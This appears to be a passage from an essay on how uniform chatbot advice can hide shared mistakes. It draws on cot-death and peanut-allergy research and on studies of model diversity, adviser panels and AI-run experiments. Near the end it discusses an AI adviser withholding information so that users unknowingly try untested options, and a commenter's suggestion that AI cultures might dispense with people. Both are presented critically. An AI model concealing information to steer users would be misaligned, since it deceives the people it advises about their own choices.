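The studies that exposed the error depended on parents who still put their babies to sleep in other positions. In the English county of Avon, 93% of the babies who died in the late 1980s had been lying on their fronts, compared with 58% of living babies. A similar study in southern California found almost no difference, with 67% of the babies who died and 68% of living babies sleeping on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that the Californian comparison was weaker because front sleeping was very common there and because the researchers had matched each baby who died with a living baby from the same hospital and ethnic group. If everyone in such a community follows the same advice, the matched babies will sleep the same way.

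The parents who rejected the advice also differed from the others. Families at low risk of cot death were probably more likely to follow official advice, which Gilbert and colleagues call the "healthy adopter" effect. An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose half of all families are at low risk, with 1 death per 1,000 babies on their backs and 3 on their fronts. The other half are at high risk, with 3 and 9. Front sleeping therefore triples the danger for everyone. If 90% of low-risk families and 30% of high-risk families follow the official advice, researchers will find these death rates:

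| Official advice | Deaths per 1,000 on the front | Deaths per 1,000 on the back | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep on the front | 4.5 | 2.75 | 1.6 |
| Sleep on the back | 8.25 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The true ratio is 3 in both rows. If front sleeping raised the risk by only half, it would seem safer than back sleeping while the authorities recommended it, with 2.25 deaths per 1,000 compared with 2.75.

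The actual studies show the same pattern, with a combined odds ratio of 2.95 in those done before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones. Gilbert and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the difference, such as parents misreporting a position they had since learned was dangerous. To avoid that problem, *Prospective cohort study of prone sleeping position and sudden infant death syndrome* (1991) followed 3,110 high-risk babies to record their sleeping positions before anyone knew which of them would die. The researchers had the sleeping position of only 15 of the 23 babies who died.

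Chatbot advice could also produce a healthy adopter effect. If the families who follow it are healthier or better off, harmful advice will look safer than it is, while good advice may look harmful if mostly people who can't afford a doctor follow it.

### Hong Kong and the older Dutch custom

Families in Hong Kong traditionally laid babies on their backs because they believed this prevented suffocation. In 1985 Davies reported in *The Lancet* that cot death was rare there, at 0.04 per 1,000 births. Lee, Chan and colleagues (1989), in *Sudden infant death syndrome in Hong Kong*, checked this by examining babies who died unexpectedly over one year. They found a rate of 0.3 per 1,000, compared with about 2 to 4 in many Western countries. They thought the earlier figure was lower because pathologists had used different diagnostic criteria.

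Lee and her co-authors also interviewed the parents of 16 of the babies who had died and compared them with 32 living babies. Seven of the 16 had usually slept on their fronts, compared with two of the 32. So some babies in Hong Kong were exceptions to the custom of back sleeping, and comparing them with the others suggested the same conclusion as comparing Hong Kong with the West. Edith Lau, one of the researchers, later claimed that the team had been among the first to suggest that back sleeping protects babies (Wilcox, 1995, *Hong Kong*).

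The comparison between Hong Kong and the West was a useful clue but weak evidence on its own, because countries differ in too many ways for a low death rate to show which custom is responsible. Lee and her co-authors also suggested that crowded homes might protect babies by surrounding them with noise and activity. *A case-control study of unexpected infant death in Hong Kong* (Nelson, To and colleagues, 2006) reports that the rate there then fell to 0.16 per 1,000 or less by 1999–2002, although back sleeping had long been the custom. *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland* reports that Finland also had a low rate, averaging 0.41 per 1,000 between 1969 and 1980. Clinics there began to recommend back sleeping only in the 1990s.

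The first statistically convincing evidence came from London and Northern Ireland, years before anyone drew attention to Hong Kong. Researchers therefore found the mistake mainly through variation within communities. The Hong Kong custom still mattered, because parents in a large modern city had kept laying babies on their backs without the wave of choking that Spock's argument predicted.

In the Netherlands, an older custom helped people correct the mistake of putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Dutch parents didn't usually do this until the early 1970s, and they began returning to the older positions after a widely publicised lecture in October 1987 on its possible danger. Registered cot deaths fell from 1.04 per 1,000 births in 1986 to 0.44 in 1991 (de Jonge, Burgmeijer and colleagues, 1993, *Sleeping position for infants and cot death in The Netherlands 1985-91*). Many Dutch grandparents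 would have remembered the safer custom. In the United States, where front sleeping was common for longer than anywhere else, grandparents were more likely to have used the dangerous position.

### Advice to avoid peanuts

Differences between communities played a much larger part in exposing a mistake about peanuts. Peanut allergy kept increasing after guidelines in Britain in 1998 and the United States in 2000 told families to keep peanuts and other common causes of allergy away from babies at high risk of allergies. The advice had seemed sensible because a child who never eats peanuts can't react to eating them.

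Du Toit, Katz and colleagues (2008), in *Early consumption of peanuts in infancy*, compared about 8,600 Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel. They chose Jewish children in both countries to reduce genetic differences, and picked a region near Tel Aviv that resembled north London. In Britain, 73 of 3,943 children (1.85%) had a peanut allergy, compared with 8 of 4,657 (0.17%) in Israel.

A second survey asked mothers what their babies ate. By nine months, 69% of the Israeli babies were eating peanut, compared with 10% of the British babies. Israeli babies mostly ate it in snacks made from peanut butter. The researchers found that these snacks and British peanut butter contained similar amounts of the proteins that cause the allergy, so the British product wasn't more dangerous.

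British children had more eczema and asthma, but after the researchers allowed for such conditions and for other food allergies, the risk of peanut allergy was still 5.8 times as high in Britain. After the same adjustment, egg allergy was only 1.8 times as common and milk allergy 1.3 times. That suggests a cause specific to peanuts, since a general tendency towards allergies should have affected the other foods as well.

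The difference in allergy to tree nuts, such as walnuts, is harder to explain. It was 8.4 times as common in Britain, although babies in both countries started eating tree nuts at similar ages. Du Toit and his co-authors suggest that eating peanuts may also protect against tree nut allergy, because the two foods contain related proteins. Another possible explanation is that some unmeasured difference between the countries affects all nut allergies.

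This would have been harder to learn from Britain alone, even though a fifth of the British babies aged 8 to 14 months ate peanut. Parents with allergies in the family had the most reason to follow the advice to avoid peanuts, so babies who avoided them would probably have had more allergies even if avoidance had no effect. Israeli babies ate peanut because it was a common food there, whatever their family's risk. A difference in custom between two similar communities can therefore be better evidence than a difference between neighbours who each chose for their own reasons.

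Du Toit and colleagues still advised keeping the recommendations unchanged until a randomised trial had tested the idea. Their team had already begun one, and *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reported the results. The researchers randomly assigned 640 babies with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until age five. At the start, they gave each baby a skin-prick test to see whether the skin already reacted to peanut extract.

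| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five after avoiding peanut | Allergic at five after eating peanut |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction (530 children) | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mild reaction (98 children) | 35.3% | 10.6% |

In the larger group, eating peanut prevented about one allergy for every eight or nine babies. Because the babies were assigned at random, differences between families could no longer explain the result. The result applies directly only to high-risk babies, and the researchers excluded those with strong skin reactions.

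The trial appeared 17 years after the British guideline. The authorities had already withdrawn the advice in 2008, and studies had repeatedly found that removing foods from babies' diets didn't prevent allergies. Other evidence, including animal experiments in which early feeding produced tolerance, suggested that avoidance might do harm. But the researchers say that the contrast between Britain and Israel led them to the hypothesis they tested. If parents in London and Tel Aviv had all followed the same chatbot's advice to avoid peanuts, that contrast wouldn't have existed.

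### When two advisers disagree

A person with no rival tradition to compare can still ask a second adviser. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, so she has a reason to check before following either.

How often a second adviser exposes the first one's mistakes depends on whether the two share their errors. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions, each with one right and three wrong options, and gets 100 of them wrong. A second model also errs on 10% of questions, independently of the first, and chooses among the wrong options at random. The chance that it repeats any given wrong answer from the first model is 10% × 1/3, or about 3%. It therefore disagrees with the first model on about 97 of the 100 errors, which exposes them.

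Now suppose the second model is just as accurate but also gets wrong 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It then repeats 60% × 60%, or 36%, of the first model's errors. The two models' answers differ on the other 64%, which exposes those errors. These rates are assumptions, since measured rates vary with the test, but pairs of models on one leaderboard gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

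In the last row of the table, the second adviser is a grandmother instead of a model. She is wrong 30% of the time, and her errors are independent of the chatbot's. A false alarm is a question that the chatbot gets right and the second adviser gets wrong.

| Second adviser | Chatbot errors exposed | Chatbot errors hidden | False alarms | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with independent errors | 97 | 3 | 90 | 0.4% |
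| Model with shared errors | 64 | 36 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Grandmother with independent errors | 90 | 10 | 270 | 1.6% |

When the two models share errors, the second disagrees less often and so seems more reassuring, but an answer that both give is about ten times as likely to be wrong. The grandmother makes three times as many mistakes as the second model but exposes far more of the chatbot's errors. Most of her objections are mistaken, though, so someone has to find out which ones deserve attention. She loses her advantage if she learned from the same sources as the model. In 1990, for example, an American grandmother who had followed Benjamin Spock would have confirmed the mistaken advice to lay a baby on its front to sleep.

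Disagreement also doesn't help people find a mistake if they ignore it. The baby books never agreed about sleeping position. Even while front sleeping was in fashion, many books recommended the side or back, and one author warned in 1966 that front sleeping was an "American fashion" that risked suffocation. A mother who bought two books might have found that they contradicted each other, but she had no way to tell which was right. Researchers could have gathered evidence to settle the question, but for 16 years nobody published any.

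Still, because those books contradicted each other, parents did not all do the same thing, which later made the comparisons possible. A chatbot that gave everyone the most common recommendation would have hidden the disagreement and removed much of the variety. A chatbot that told parents the books disagreed and that nobody had tested the advice would have been more useful than any single book.

Some flaws can escape every user, however carefully she checks her own answer, because the answer is bad only when many people receive it. Suppose a chatbot gives the same password to one in fifty users who ask for a random one. The password may be long and look random, and checking with a second chatbot wouldn't reveal the problem, because users would expect it to offer a different password. But a thief who knew about the repetition could open 2% of these users' accounts by trying that password once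 on each. If 20 of the users compared passwords, there would be only about a 6% chance that two or more of them had received it. The provider could find the repetition if it looked, since 10,000 answers would contain about 200 copies.

### Trials, trends and knowledge of causes

Researchers can expose a mistake even when everyone makes it and there is no healthier community to compare with. They can run trials, follow changes over time, and work out how a practice causes harm, but each method has limits.

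A randomised trial creates its own variation. Even if every family had avoided peanuts, researchers could have asked half the families in a trial to start feeding peanut to their babies, and an even split gives the most precise comparison for a given number of people. But somebody must first suspect the practice and persuade parents and funders that it's worth testing. The peanut trial took more than eight years from first enrolment to publication, even though the allergy appears by the age of five and developed in more than one in eight high-risk babies who avoided peanut.

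For cot death, a trial would have been much harder. Gilbert and her co-authors found no randomised trials of sleeping position. *Obstructive sleep apnea is position dependent in young infants* uses Finland's low rates of cot death before the campaigns to estimate that a safety study would need more than 7,600 babies to detect a difference as large as that between front and back sleeping. Researchers also can't ethically assign babies to a position once they have good reason to think it kills. Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar (2022) reviewed 54 studies, 43 of them observational, in *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns*. Observational studies can still compare positions because about one-fifth of American mothers don't lay their babies on their backs, according to Ding, Peng and colleagues (2024) in *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants*.

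Researchers can also compare the same population before and after a change. Gilbert and colleagues regard the fall in deaths after the campaigns as the strongest evidence that sleeping on the front was dangerous for babies. This comparison works even if everyone follows the same advice. A shared AI adviser could make the evidence clearer, because a provider can change the advice for all its users on one day, whereas new editions of baby books take years to replace old ones.

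The weakness of before-and-after comparisons is that everyone also experiences whatever else changes. Suppose N farmers switch methods together, and u is the standard deviation of differences between years that affect every field, such as rainfall. A comparison of the last year before the switch with the first year after it has this standard error:

standard error = √(2s² / N + 2u²)

With 10,000 farmers, s = 3 sacks and u = 1 sack, the result is 1.41 sacks. With a million farmers it is still 1.41, because adding farmers doesn't average out the weather. Ten years of records on each side of the switch would reduce it to about 0.45, if the years varied independently. Two groups who use different methods in the same year have the same weather, so its effect largely cancels out when they are compared. That is why the same 10,000 farmers, divided evenly between two methods, gave a standard error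 of 0.06.

Cot deaths fell so fast, and in so many countries, that changes other than the campaigns could hardly explain the whole decline. But *International time trends in sudden unexpected infant death, 1969–2012* points out that the campaigns' success might have hidden the effects of other changes at the same time. It also notes that Japan's rate was low in the 1980s and later increased.

The earlier rise in cot deaths should also have been a warning, but people explained it away. Britain began to register sudden infant death as a separate cause only in 1971, so it seemed plausible that doctors were just renaming deaths they had once blamed on breathing problems. Researchers didn't publish clear evidence of a real increase until the 1990s. With peanuts, a rising rate of allergy could even have looked like a reason to avoid them more strictly. Trends are most convincing after people have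 reversed the advice, so they need some other reason to reverse it in the first place.

Knowledge of causes can supply that reason. Chemists can measure cyanide in manioc flour without finding a village that prepares it differently. But a plausible mechanism can also help a mistake persist. Woolley's experiment with blankets helped end the first campaign against front sleeping, and Spock's warning about choking persuaded parents for decades, although Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence for it. The Finnish study does support Spock's concern about head shape, reporting that flattened heads became more common as back sleeping spread. Comparisons of sleeping positions saved babies even though researchers still don't know the underlying cause of cot death.

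These methods are least reliable when a harm is slow, spread thinly over many people, and unrecorded. Deaths are hard to overlook, yet the correction still took decades. A common rule about toddlers' meals might, for example, reduce their adult height by half a centimetre. If height has a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, researchers would need about 20,000 people, half of whom had followed the rule, to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.1 centimetres. If 99% had followed it, they would need about 500,000. They would also have to wait until the toddlers grew up, and by then diets and illnesses would have changed in many other ways.

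They would also need to know who had followed the rule. If parents got it from a chatbot, the provider may have the conversation, but it doesn't know whether the family took the advice or how tall the child became. The doctor who measures the child doesn't know what the parents asked, and the parents may have forgotten. Nobody would then have the information to connect the rule with the child's height. Nobody would have a reason to look for it either, because a child half a centimetre shorter doesn't seem unwell.

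## Ways to keep or create variation

A chatbot that chose each farmer's sowing method at random would create plenty of variety, but hardly any of it would help people find a better method. Suppose 10,000 farmers with similar fields receive 1,000 different methods, ten farmers to each. If harvests vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 3 sacks, the average for each method has a standard error of about 0.95 sacks. Even if all the methods were equally good, the one with the best results would appear to beat the overall average by about 3 sacks. If the same farmers were split evenly between two methods, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.06 sacks. People can learn from variety only if each method has enough similar users and somebody compares their results.

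### More varied answers from one model

The oldest way to vary a model's answers is to raise its temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. For example, when a model reaches the word that decides the sowing method, it might give one method a probability of 85% and three others 5% each. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so the favourite falls to 58% and the others rise to 14% each.

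Raising the temperature affects every word of an answer, including those where only one choice is right. Suppose the right word has a probability of 99% and a hundred wrong words have 0.01% each. At a temperature of 2, the model picks a wrong word half the time. Providers can exclude very unlikely words, but that may also exclude a rare method worth trying. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) examines why such sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful diversity, and warns that simply counting differences is misleading when many of the answers are poor.

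Users can also ask a model for several answers at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, for example, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and then picks one at random. The guide attributes the narrow range of ordinary answers to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer text that sounds familiar. Asking for a list brings back answers that tuning has made unlikely when the user asks for only one.

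Asking for probabilities along with a list of answers may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities after the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. A farmer who wants alternatives can simply ask for them. But if every farmer gets the same list and picks the first item, farming in the district will be no more varied than before.

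Providers can also retrain the model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by how often two answers to the same question coincide. If p is the share of answers of each kind, the chance of a coincidence is

C = Σ p²

Let C be the chance that two choices match. Dividing the model's C by the C of the people it should resemble gives a ratio of 1 if the model is as varied as they are, and 2 if it offers half as many effective choices. If farmers use four methods equally often, two farmers chosen at random use the same method 25% of the time. If the model recommends one method 85% of the time, two of its recommendations match 73% of the time, so its ratio is 2.9.

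Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models further on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough human answers all four came close to 1. They did the same with people's solutions to programming problems. These ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models were more varied than people, and training moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below. They also proved that the gap in C can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the model predicts human answers. A model that predicts them nearly perfectly must therefore be about as varied as people.

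Training a model to match the range of human answers works against narrowness, but it also reproduces people's mistakes. If a fifth of the cooks in Bandundu soaked their manioc for one night, a model trained to match them would recommend one night to a fifth of its users. The programming test partly avoids this problem because its human reference consisted of solutions accepted as correct. Nobody has a comparable collection of infant-feeding rules that work. Later tuning on raters' preferences may also undo the improvement. Skobelev and his co-authors note that common forms of such tuning aim at a narrow range of answers, so more preference data wouldn't widen it.

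*PRISM* (2026) trains a model to vary its answers on demand. This is meant to help it improve through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the successful ones. If all the attempts are versions of one solution, training has nothing better to strengthen, which is the same problem as in the maize district. *PRISM* kept the attempts diverse during this training in mathematics and programming. A computer can check those answers immediately, so the model can vary widely and training can discard the failures. A new rule for weaning would have to be checked by families instead.

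### Answers fitted to the user

Personalisation could preserve the variety that users already have. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modelled this for writing style, which they represent as the frequencies of features such as particular words and sentence structures. Each writer has a preferred style but also drifts towards the model's. If λ is the pull of the model, a writer who uses a shared, unchanging model ends up with the style

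(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

If λ is the same for everyone, the difference between any two writers' styles shrinks to 1 − λ times the difference between the styles they prefer. Retraining the shared model on its users' writing changes the style they converge on, but not how much their styles differ.

Suppose each writer has her own model, which learns partly from her writing and partly from everybody's. If ρ is the share that comes from her own writing, the remaining difference is (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ). The table shows the results for a strong pull, λ = 0.8.

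| Share of the model's learning that comes from its own user | Difference between writers that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% |

Most of the benefit of personalising a model comes only when it learns almost entirely from its own user. In simulations by Thejaswi and colleagues with 100 imaginary writers, an index of diversity rose from 0.057 without personalisation to 0.171 with the maximum. They didn't fit their numbers to real writers, so the threefold increase illustrates the effect but doesn't predict its size in practice.

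They also show why writers may give up more of their own style than is good for the group. A conventional style is easier to read, but each writer who adopts it makes everybody else less distinctive. Suppose readability has a weight of 3 in each writer's satisfaction, while faithfulness to her own style and being different from others each have a weight of 1. By their equations, writers move two-thirds of the way to the model's style, but moving halfway would be best for the group. Someone who refuses to conform still loses out, because there is less variety around her. If people don't value being different, the convergence is harmless.

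The model covers only style, and its results may not carry over to practices. Suppose a chatbot tells every farmer on sandy soil to sow early and every farmer on clay to sow late. A survey would find two methods in the district, but if the early sowers harvest 9 sacks and the late sowers 11, nobody can tell whether the larger harvest comes from late sowing or from the clay. To find out, some farmers on sandy soil would have to sow late. Perfect personalisation prevents this, because people in the same situation always get the same advice. If the advice for one type of soil is wrong, every farmer with that soil gets the wrong advice.

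Fitting advice to a user's beliefs creates a different problem. A chatbot that learned a family's customs and supported them would have kept some babies on their backs when front sleeping was in fashion. It would also have kept others on their fronts after the evidence had changed. Families who hold different beliefs differ in income and health as well, so comparing them invites the healthy adopter effect. (In O'Brien's simulations, personalised advice did help a group to search, but that adviser already knew how well every option would work for each user.)

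### Advice from several models

People can also consult more than one model. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this in an online experiment with 348 people in Japan. Participants read 50 short profiles and, depending on their group, predicted whether each American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether each person would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answers.

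With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task, but there was no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. When the five split three to two, people were no more accurate after the advice than before it. Tsuchiya and Baba think these splits confused people.

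People also responded strongly to agreement. The table covers panels of three and people whose first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched, panel unanimous | Switched, panel split | Kept a correct answer against a wrong unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
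| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser made people much more likely to stand by a correct answer. With five advisers, one dissenter also reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, though not significantly on the income task. Each combination of task and panel size had only about 30 participants, so these estimates are rough.

The advisers in this experiment were decision trees rather than chatbots. These are simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions about a profile, and GPT-4o wrote explanations for their predictions. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were each right on exactly 70% of the cases but differed on individual ones. Three independent advisers with that accuracy would all be wrong on 2.7% of cases, while three copies of one adviser would all be wrong on 30%. Chatbots lie somewhere in between. The more errors they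 share, the more often a panel of them will be unanimously wrong, and people are least likely to resist a panel when it is unanimous.

Even a good panel of models can reduce variety in a population. Suppose three models each recommend a different way of planting maize. If a third of the farmers follow each model, the district can compare three methods. If every farmer consults all three and chooses whichever argument sounds best, most may end up with the same method. A panel helps one person notice a disagreement, but a community learns more about which advice is right when different people follow different models.

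Either way, the models have to differ in their mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether developers with only one dataset can build several accurate predictors that rarely fail on the same cases. The answer depends on where the mistakes come from.

Some errors come from chance in training, such as the random numbers it starts with. Training again with new random numbers can produce a predictor that gets the case right. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works well with a "replicable" method, which nearly always makes the same prediction from two different samples if it starts from the same random numbers. If such a method is wrong about a person 5% of the time, and changes its prediction between samples at most 1% of the time, three runs on a typical sample will all be wrong about her at most 0.8% of the time. But replicable methods need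 so much data that it's usually better to split the data and train each predictor on a separate part. Each predictor may be less accurate, but they will less often all be wrong about the same person.

Other mistakes come from gaps in the data, and retraining or adding predictors on the same data doesn't fix them. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of good borrowers who look unusual on paper. A sample of 1,000 past loans has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. In that case, ten banks that each train a predictor on the sample may all reject the same good borrowers. The banks would need about 4,600 loans to get the chance of missing the group below 1%.

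Cohen and her co-authors prove these results for yes-or-no predictions and leave models that write text for future work. The point about gaps probably applies to those models too, because chatbot companies train on much the same internet text. If no one has written down how a village stores its seed, a farmer could ask every chatbot without hearing of the method. Developers who want their models to have different gaps would need sources that their competitors lack, such as recordings of older farmers.

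### Local advisers

A model that learns mainly from one community could be a source of variation. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu and colleagues, compares one global AI adviser with several local ones. It starts from a standard model of social learning, in which people repeatedly replace their beliefs with a weighted average of their own and their contacts' beliefs until everyone agrees. It then adds an AI adviser that announces its own weighted average of people's beliefs and updates it as those beliefs change. Because people give the announcement some weight, the adviser partly learns from its own earlier output.

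The population has a majority and a minority, and people mostly talk within their own group. The comparison of advisers involves two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of one. A local adviser learns about its topic only from the group that knows that topic, and that group trusts the adviser more than the other group does. The global adviser uses the same weights for both topics.

The next table applies their equations to invented numbers. The majority is two-thirds of the population, and people are five times as likely to have a contact in their own group as in the other. The truth about each topic is 1, and people who know nothing about it start at 0. The global adviser weights everyone equally, and everyone gives it a weight of 20%. Each local adviser gets a weight of 30% from its own group and 10% from the other. Every adviser gives half the weight to its own previous output.

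| Adviser | Final belief about the majority's topic | Final belief about the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| One global | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Two local | 0.88 | 0.56 |

Without an adviser, the minority's knowledge nearly disappears because the majority's ignorance outweighs it. The global adviser helps the minority's topic slightly and harms the majority's by the same amount. With one set of weights for both topics, the two final beliefs always add up to 1, so any gain on one topic is an equal loss on the other. Acemoglu and his co-authors prove that, on every topic, local advisers give better results than no adviser, and that replacing them with a global one worsens the results on at least one topic.

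They also looked for training weights that would help regardless of exactly how the groups were divided or how much each relied on the AI. A range of such weights exists if the global adviser updates slowly. Above a certain speed, practically none do, because the adviser keeps absorbing beliefs that it has just shaped. Giving the minority extra weight isn't a reliable remedy either. When people rely only lightly on the AI, it helps if the groups are moderately separate, but does harm if they mix freely or hardly at all.

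Much of the local advisers' advantage comes from two assumptions. People who know nothing about a topic don't realise it, so their uninformed views count as much as informed ones, and the global adviser can't tell who is informed. A real chatbot could rely on manioc growers for manioc and on paediatricians for fevers. If it did so correctly, it would avoid the conflict between topics without anyone building local models. Acemoglu and his co-authors leave mixtures of global and local advisers, and competition between several global ones, for later work. They suggest testing the effect of training weights in experiments, but so far their evidence is mathematical.

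Their local advisers don't preserve variation either. Everyone still ends up with the same belief about each topic, though a more accurate one. To preserve rival practices, two villages would need advisers that give different answers to the same question, perhaps because each learned from its own village's harvests. This could produce differences like the one between Tel Aviv and London that exposed the peanut mistake. But villages also differ in rain and wealth, so comparing two of them would suggest a hypothesis to test but seldom settle it. And if both advisers were adapted from the same large model, they might share its errors on any topic that local people hadn't discussed.

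### Experiments by the adviser

One adviser with millions of users could also create variation on purpose. It could use the results from many people to decide what to suggest to the next, which is the strongest argument that concentration might speed up learning.

Left to themselves, people experiment too little because, as *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) explains, the person who tries something new bears the downsides, while the benefits go mostly to people who choose later. In *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) worked out how an adviser can overcome this by controlling what it reveals. In their model, people arrive one at a time and choose between actions whose value nobody knows. The model has two actions, according to *Bayesian Exploration* (2016), which builds on their work.

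For example, suppose the familiar way of planting is equally likely to yield 12 sacks or 4, and a new way is equally likely to yield 14 or 0. The familiar way has the better average, 8 sacks against 7, so the first farmer uses it and the adviser sees her harvest. If she gets 4, the next farmer will be willing to try the new way. If she gets 12 and the adviser tells everyone, nobody will ever try the new way, even though it has an even chance of yielding 14.

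Suppose instead that the adviser keeps the first farmer's result secret. It recommends the new way to the second farmer whenever her harvest was 4 sacks, and also in 60% of the cases where it was 12. If he hears this recommendation, he can't tell which case he is in, but he can work out that the familiar way is now worth 7 sacks on average. That is no more than the new way is worth, so he has no reason to refuse. If he doesn't try the new way, the adviser can get the third farmer to try it, and everyone after that can use the better of the two.

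Later farmers then harvest 11 sacks on average, compared with 10.5 if the adviser had published everything. The second farmer does worse, because he can expect only 8 sacks, the same as with no information, instead of the 9.5 he could expect under full disclosure. With many farmers, one person's loss has little effect on the total. According to an abstract that Microsoft published for a talk on the paper, as the number of people grows, their welfare approaches what it would be if the planner could decide for them.

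The adviser can do this only because it knows more than any one farmer. It would not need secrecy if people followed its recommendations anyway. *Bayesian Exploration* points out that the problem then becomes a multi-armed bandit, the well-studied problem of finding the best of several slot machines while playing them. So deference makes experiments easier to run, even though it also makes uniform advice dangerous. But a central adviser can weaken people's own efforts to learn. Glazer, Kremer and Perry (2018), in *Crowd Learning without Herding*, find that information about other people's choices can lead people to investigate less themselves and can start harmful cascades. The best policy in their model reveals only some of that information.

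Random assignment could settle many practical questions quickly. Suppose a million parents ask a chatbot how to treat a baby's rash, and the rash returns in 10% of cases. If the chatbot recommends an alternative to a random 1% of them, 10,000 babies get it. Their rate then has a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000) = 0.003

That is 0.3 percentage points. The rate among the other 990,000 is known far more precisely, so the comparison would usually detect a one-point difference. If the alternative were one point worse, the rash would return in about 100 more babies. If it were one point better, switching the others to it would prevent about 9,900 recurrences in every further million babies.

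Here, the random differences in advice are also the differences that can be tested. Chatbots already vary their answers at random when several people ask the same question, but providers generally don't learn the results. They would have to ask parents weeks later what they did and what happened. If only 5% of the parents in the smaller group replied, the standard error would rise from 0.3 to 1.3 points, and parents whose babies did badly might be more likely to reply. If only half of the parents followed the advice, the difference between the groups would be half as large, and the provider would need four times as many parents to measure it equally well.

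The assignment also has to be random among people for whom both treatments are suitable. If the chatbot offered the alternative only to parents who asked for something different, differences between the two groups of parents could affect the results. Testing norms such as bride price would require whole communities rather than scattered individuals, and the precision would depend on the number of communities.

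Consent conflicts with Kremer's method. The second farmer cooperates because he doesn't know whether the first harvest was 12 sacks or 4. If the adviser told him it was 12, he would refuse. Most people would object to a chatbot that concealed this kind of information about their child's treatment. A provider could instead ask for volunteers and limit trials to questions on which experts are unsure. Nobody would then receive advice that the adviser believed to be worse. That limit would rule out some of the most valuable experiments, in which a familiar method works well and an unfamiliar one might work better, but volunteers who know the odds could still agree to those.

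A provider must also be willing to find out that its advice was wrong. If a company announced that its advice on rashes had been worse than the alternative for three years, it might face lawsuits, which gives it a reason never to compare the two. If a provider judged answers by whether users liked them, its experiments would make the advice more pleasant without making it safer, and slow harms would be as hard to study as before. The women of Bandundu, for example, would have rated short soaking of cassava highly on market day, before the harm appeared. Outside researchers could choose which outcomes to measure and publish the results, but they would need the provider's cooperation to reach its users.

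Large trials also compare only methods that somebody has proposed. If a chatbot invents both alternatives, a method that a village has used for centuries may never be tested. Experiments therefore work best when the varied models or local advisers discussed above propose the methods and researchers use random assignment to find out which ones work.

### Competing AI cultures

Experiments of this kind work better for seeds and rashes than for norms, which are Robin Hanson's main concern. He hopes that AIs themselves could restore the missing competition between cultures. He means AIs with roughly human abilities, or "ems" (computer emulations of human brains), not today's chatbots.

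*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that selection among digital minds would be strong. Owners could copy them faster than the economy grows, so their wages would fall to what they need to keep running, and groups with poor norms would fail as easily as poor societies did centuries ago. The effect on variety is less certain, because cheap communication would push digital minds towards a single culture, but different groups might handle the change from biological to digital life differently. The paper finds no reason to expect digital minds to drift less than people do, and argues that everything about them would change faster.

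He is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Most people oppose giving markets much more control over human life, but they seem readier to accept it for AIs. He thinks capitalism could drive cultural evolution strongly enough to end the drift. He says people could prevent this if they loved AIs and protected them from markets, as they protect one another, or if they feared AIs and passed laws tying them to human culture. He therefore hopes people will see AIs as neither sacred nor evil.

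A reader commenting below the post objects that "adaptive" has several meanings here. Markets would favour AIs that make money for their owners, because those AIs get copied, but they need not be good for people. The reader adds that the obvious adaptation for an AI culture would be to do without people altogether, and points out that modern capitalist societies have much lower birth rates, the symptom of drift that worries Hanson most. A commenter on the earlier post questions the selection pressure itself, since poverty and especially disease should be easy to prevent in a virtual world.

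Hanson's proposal also moves the variation from human cultures to AI cultures. If a thousand AI firms each tried a different way of sharing work and settling disputes, people might learn something about organisations, but they would learn little about marriage or raising children, because AI minds reproduce by copying. Even for norms that both humans and AIs could use, people would have to decide which AI cultures were doing well by human standards. The AI cultures might also start out very similar, since minds copied from a few original models would bring the same assumptions to every firm.
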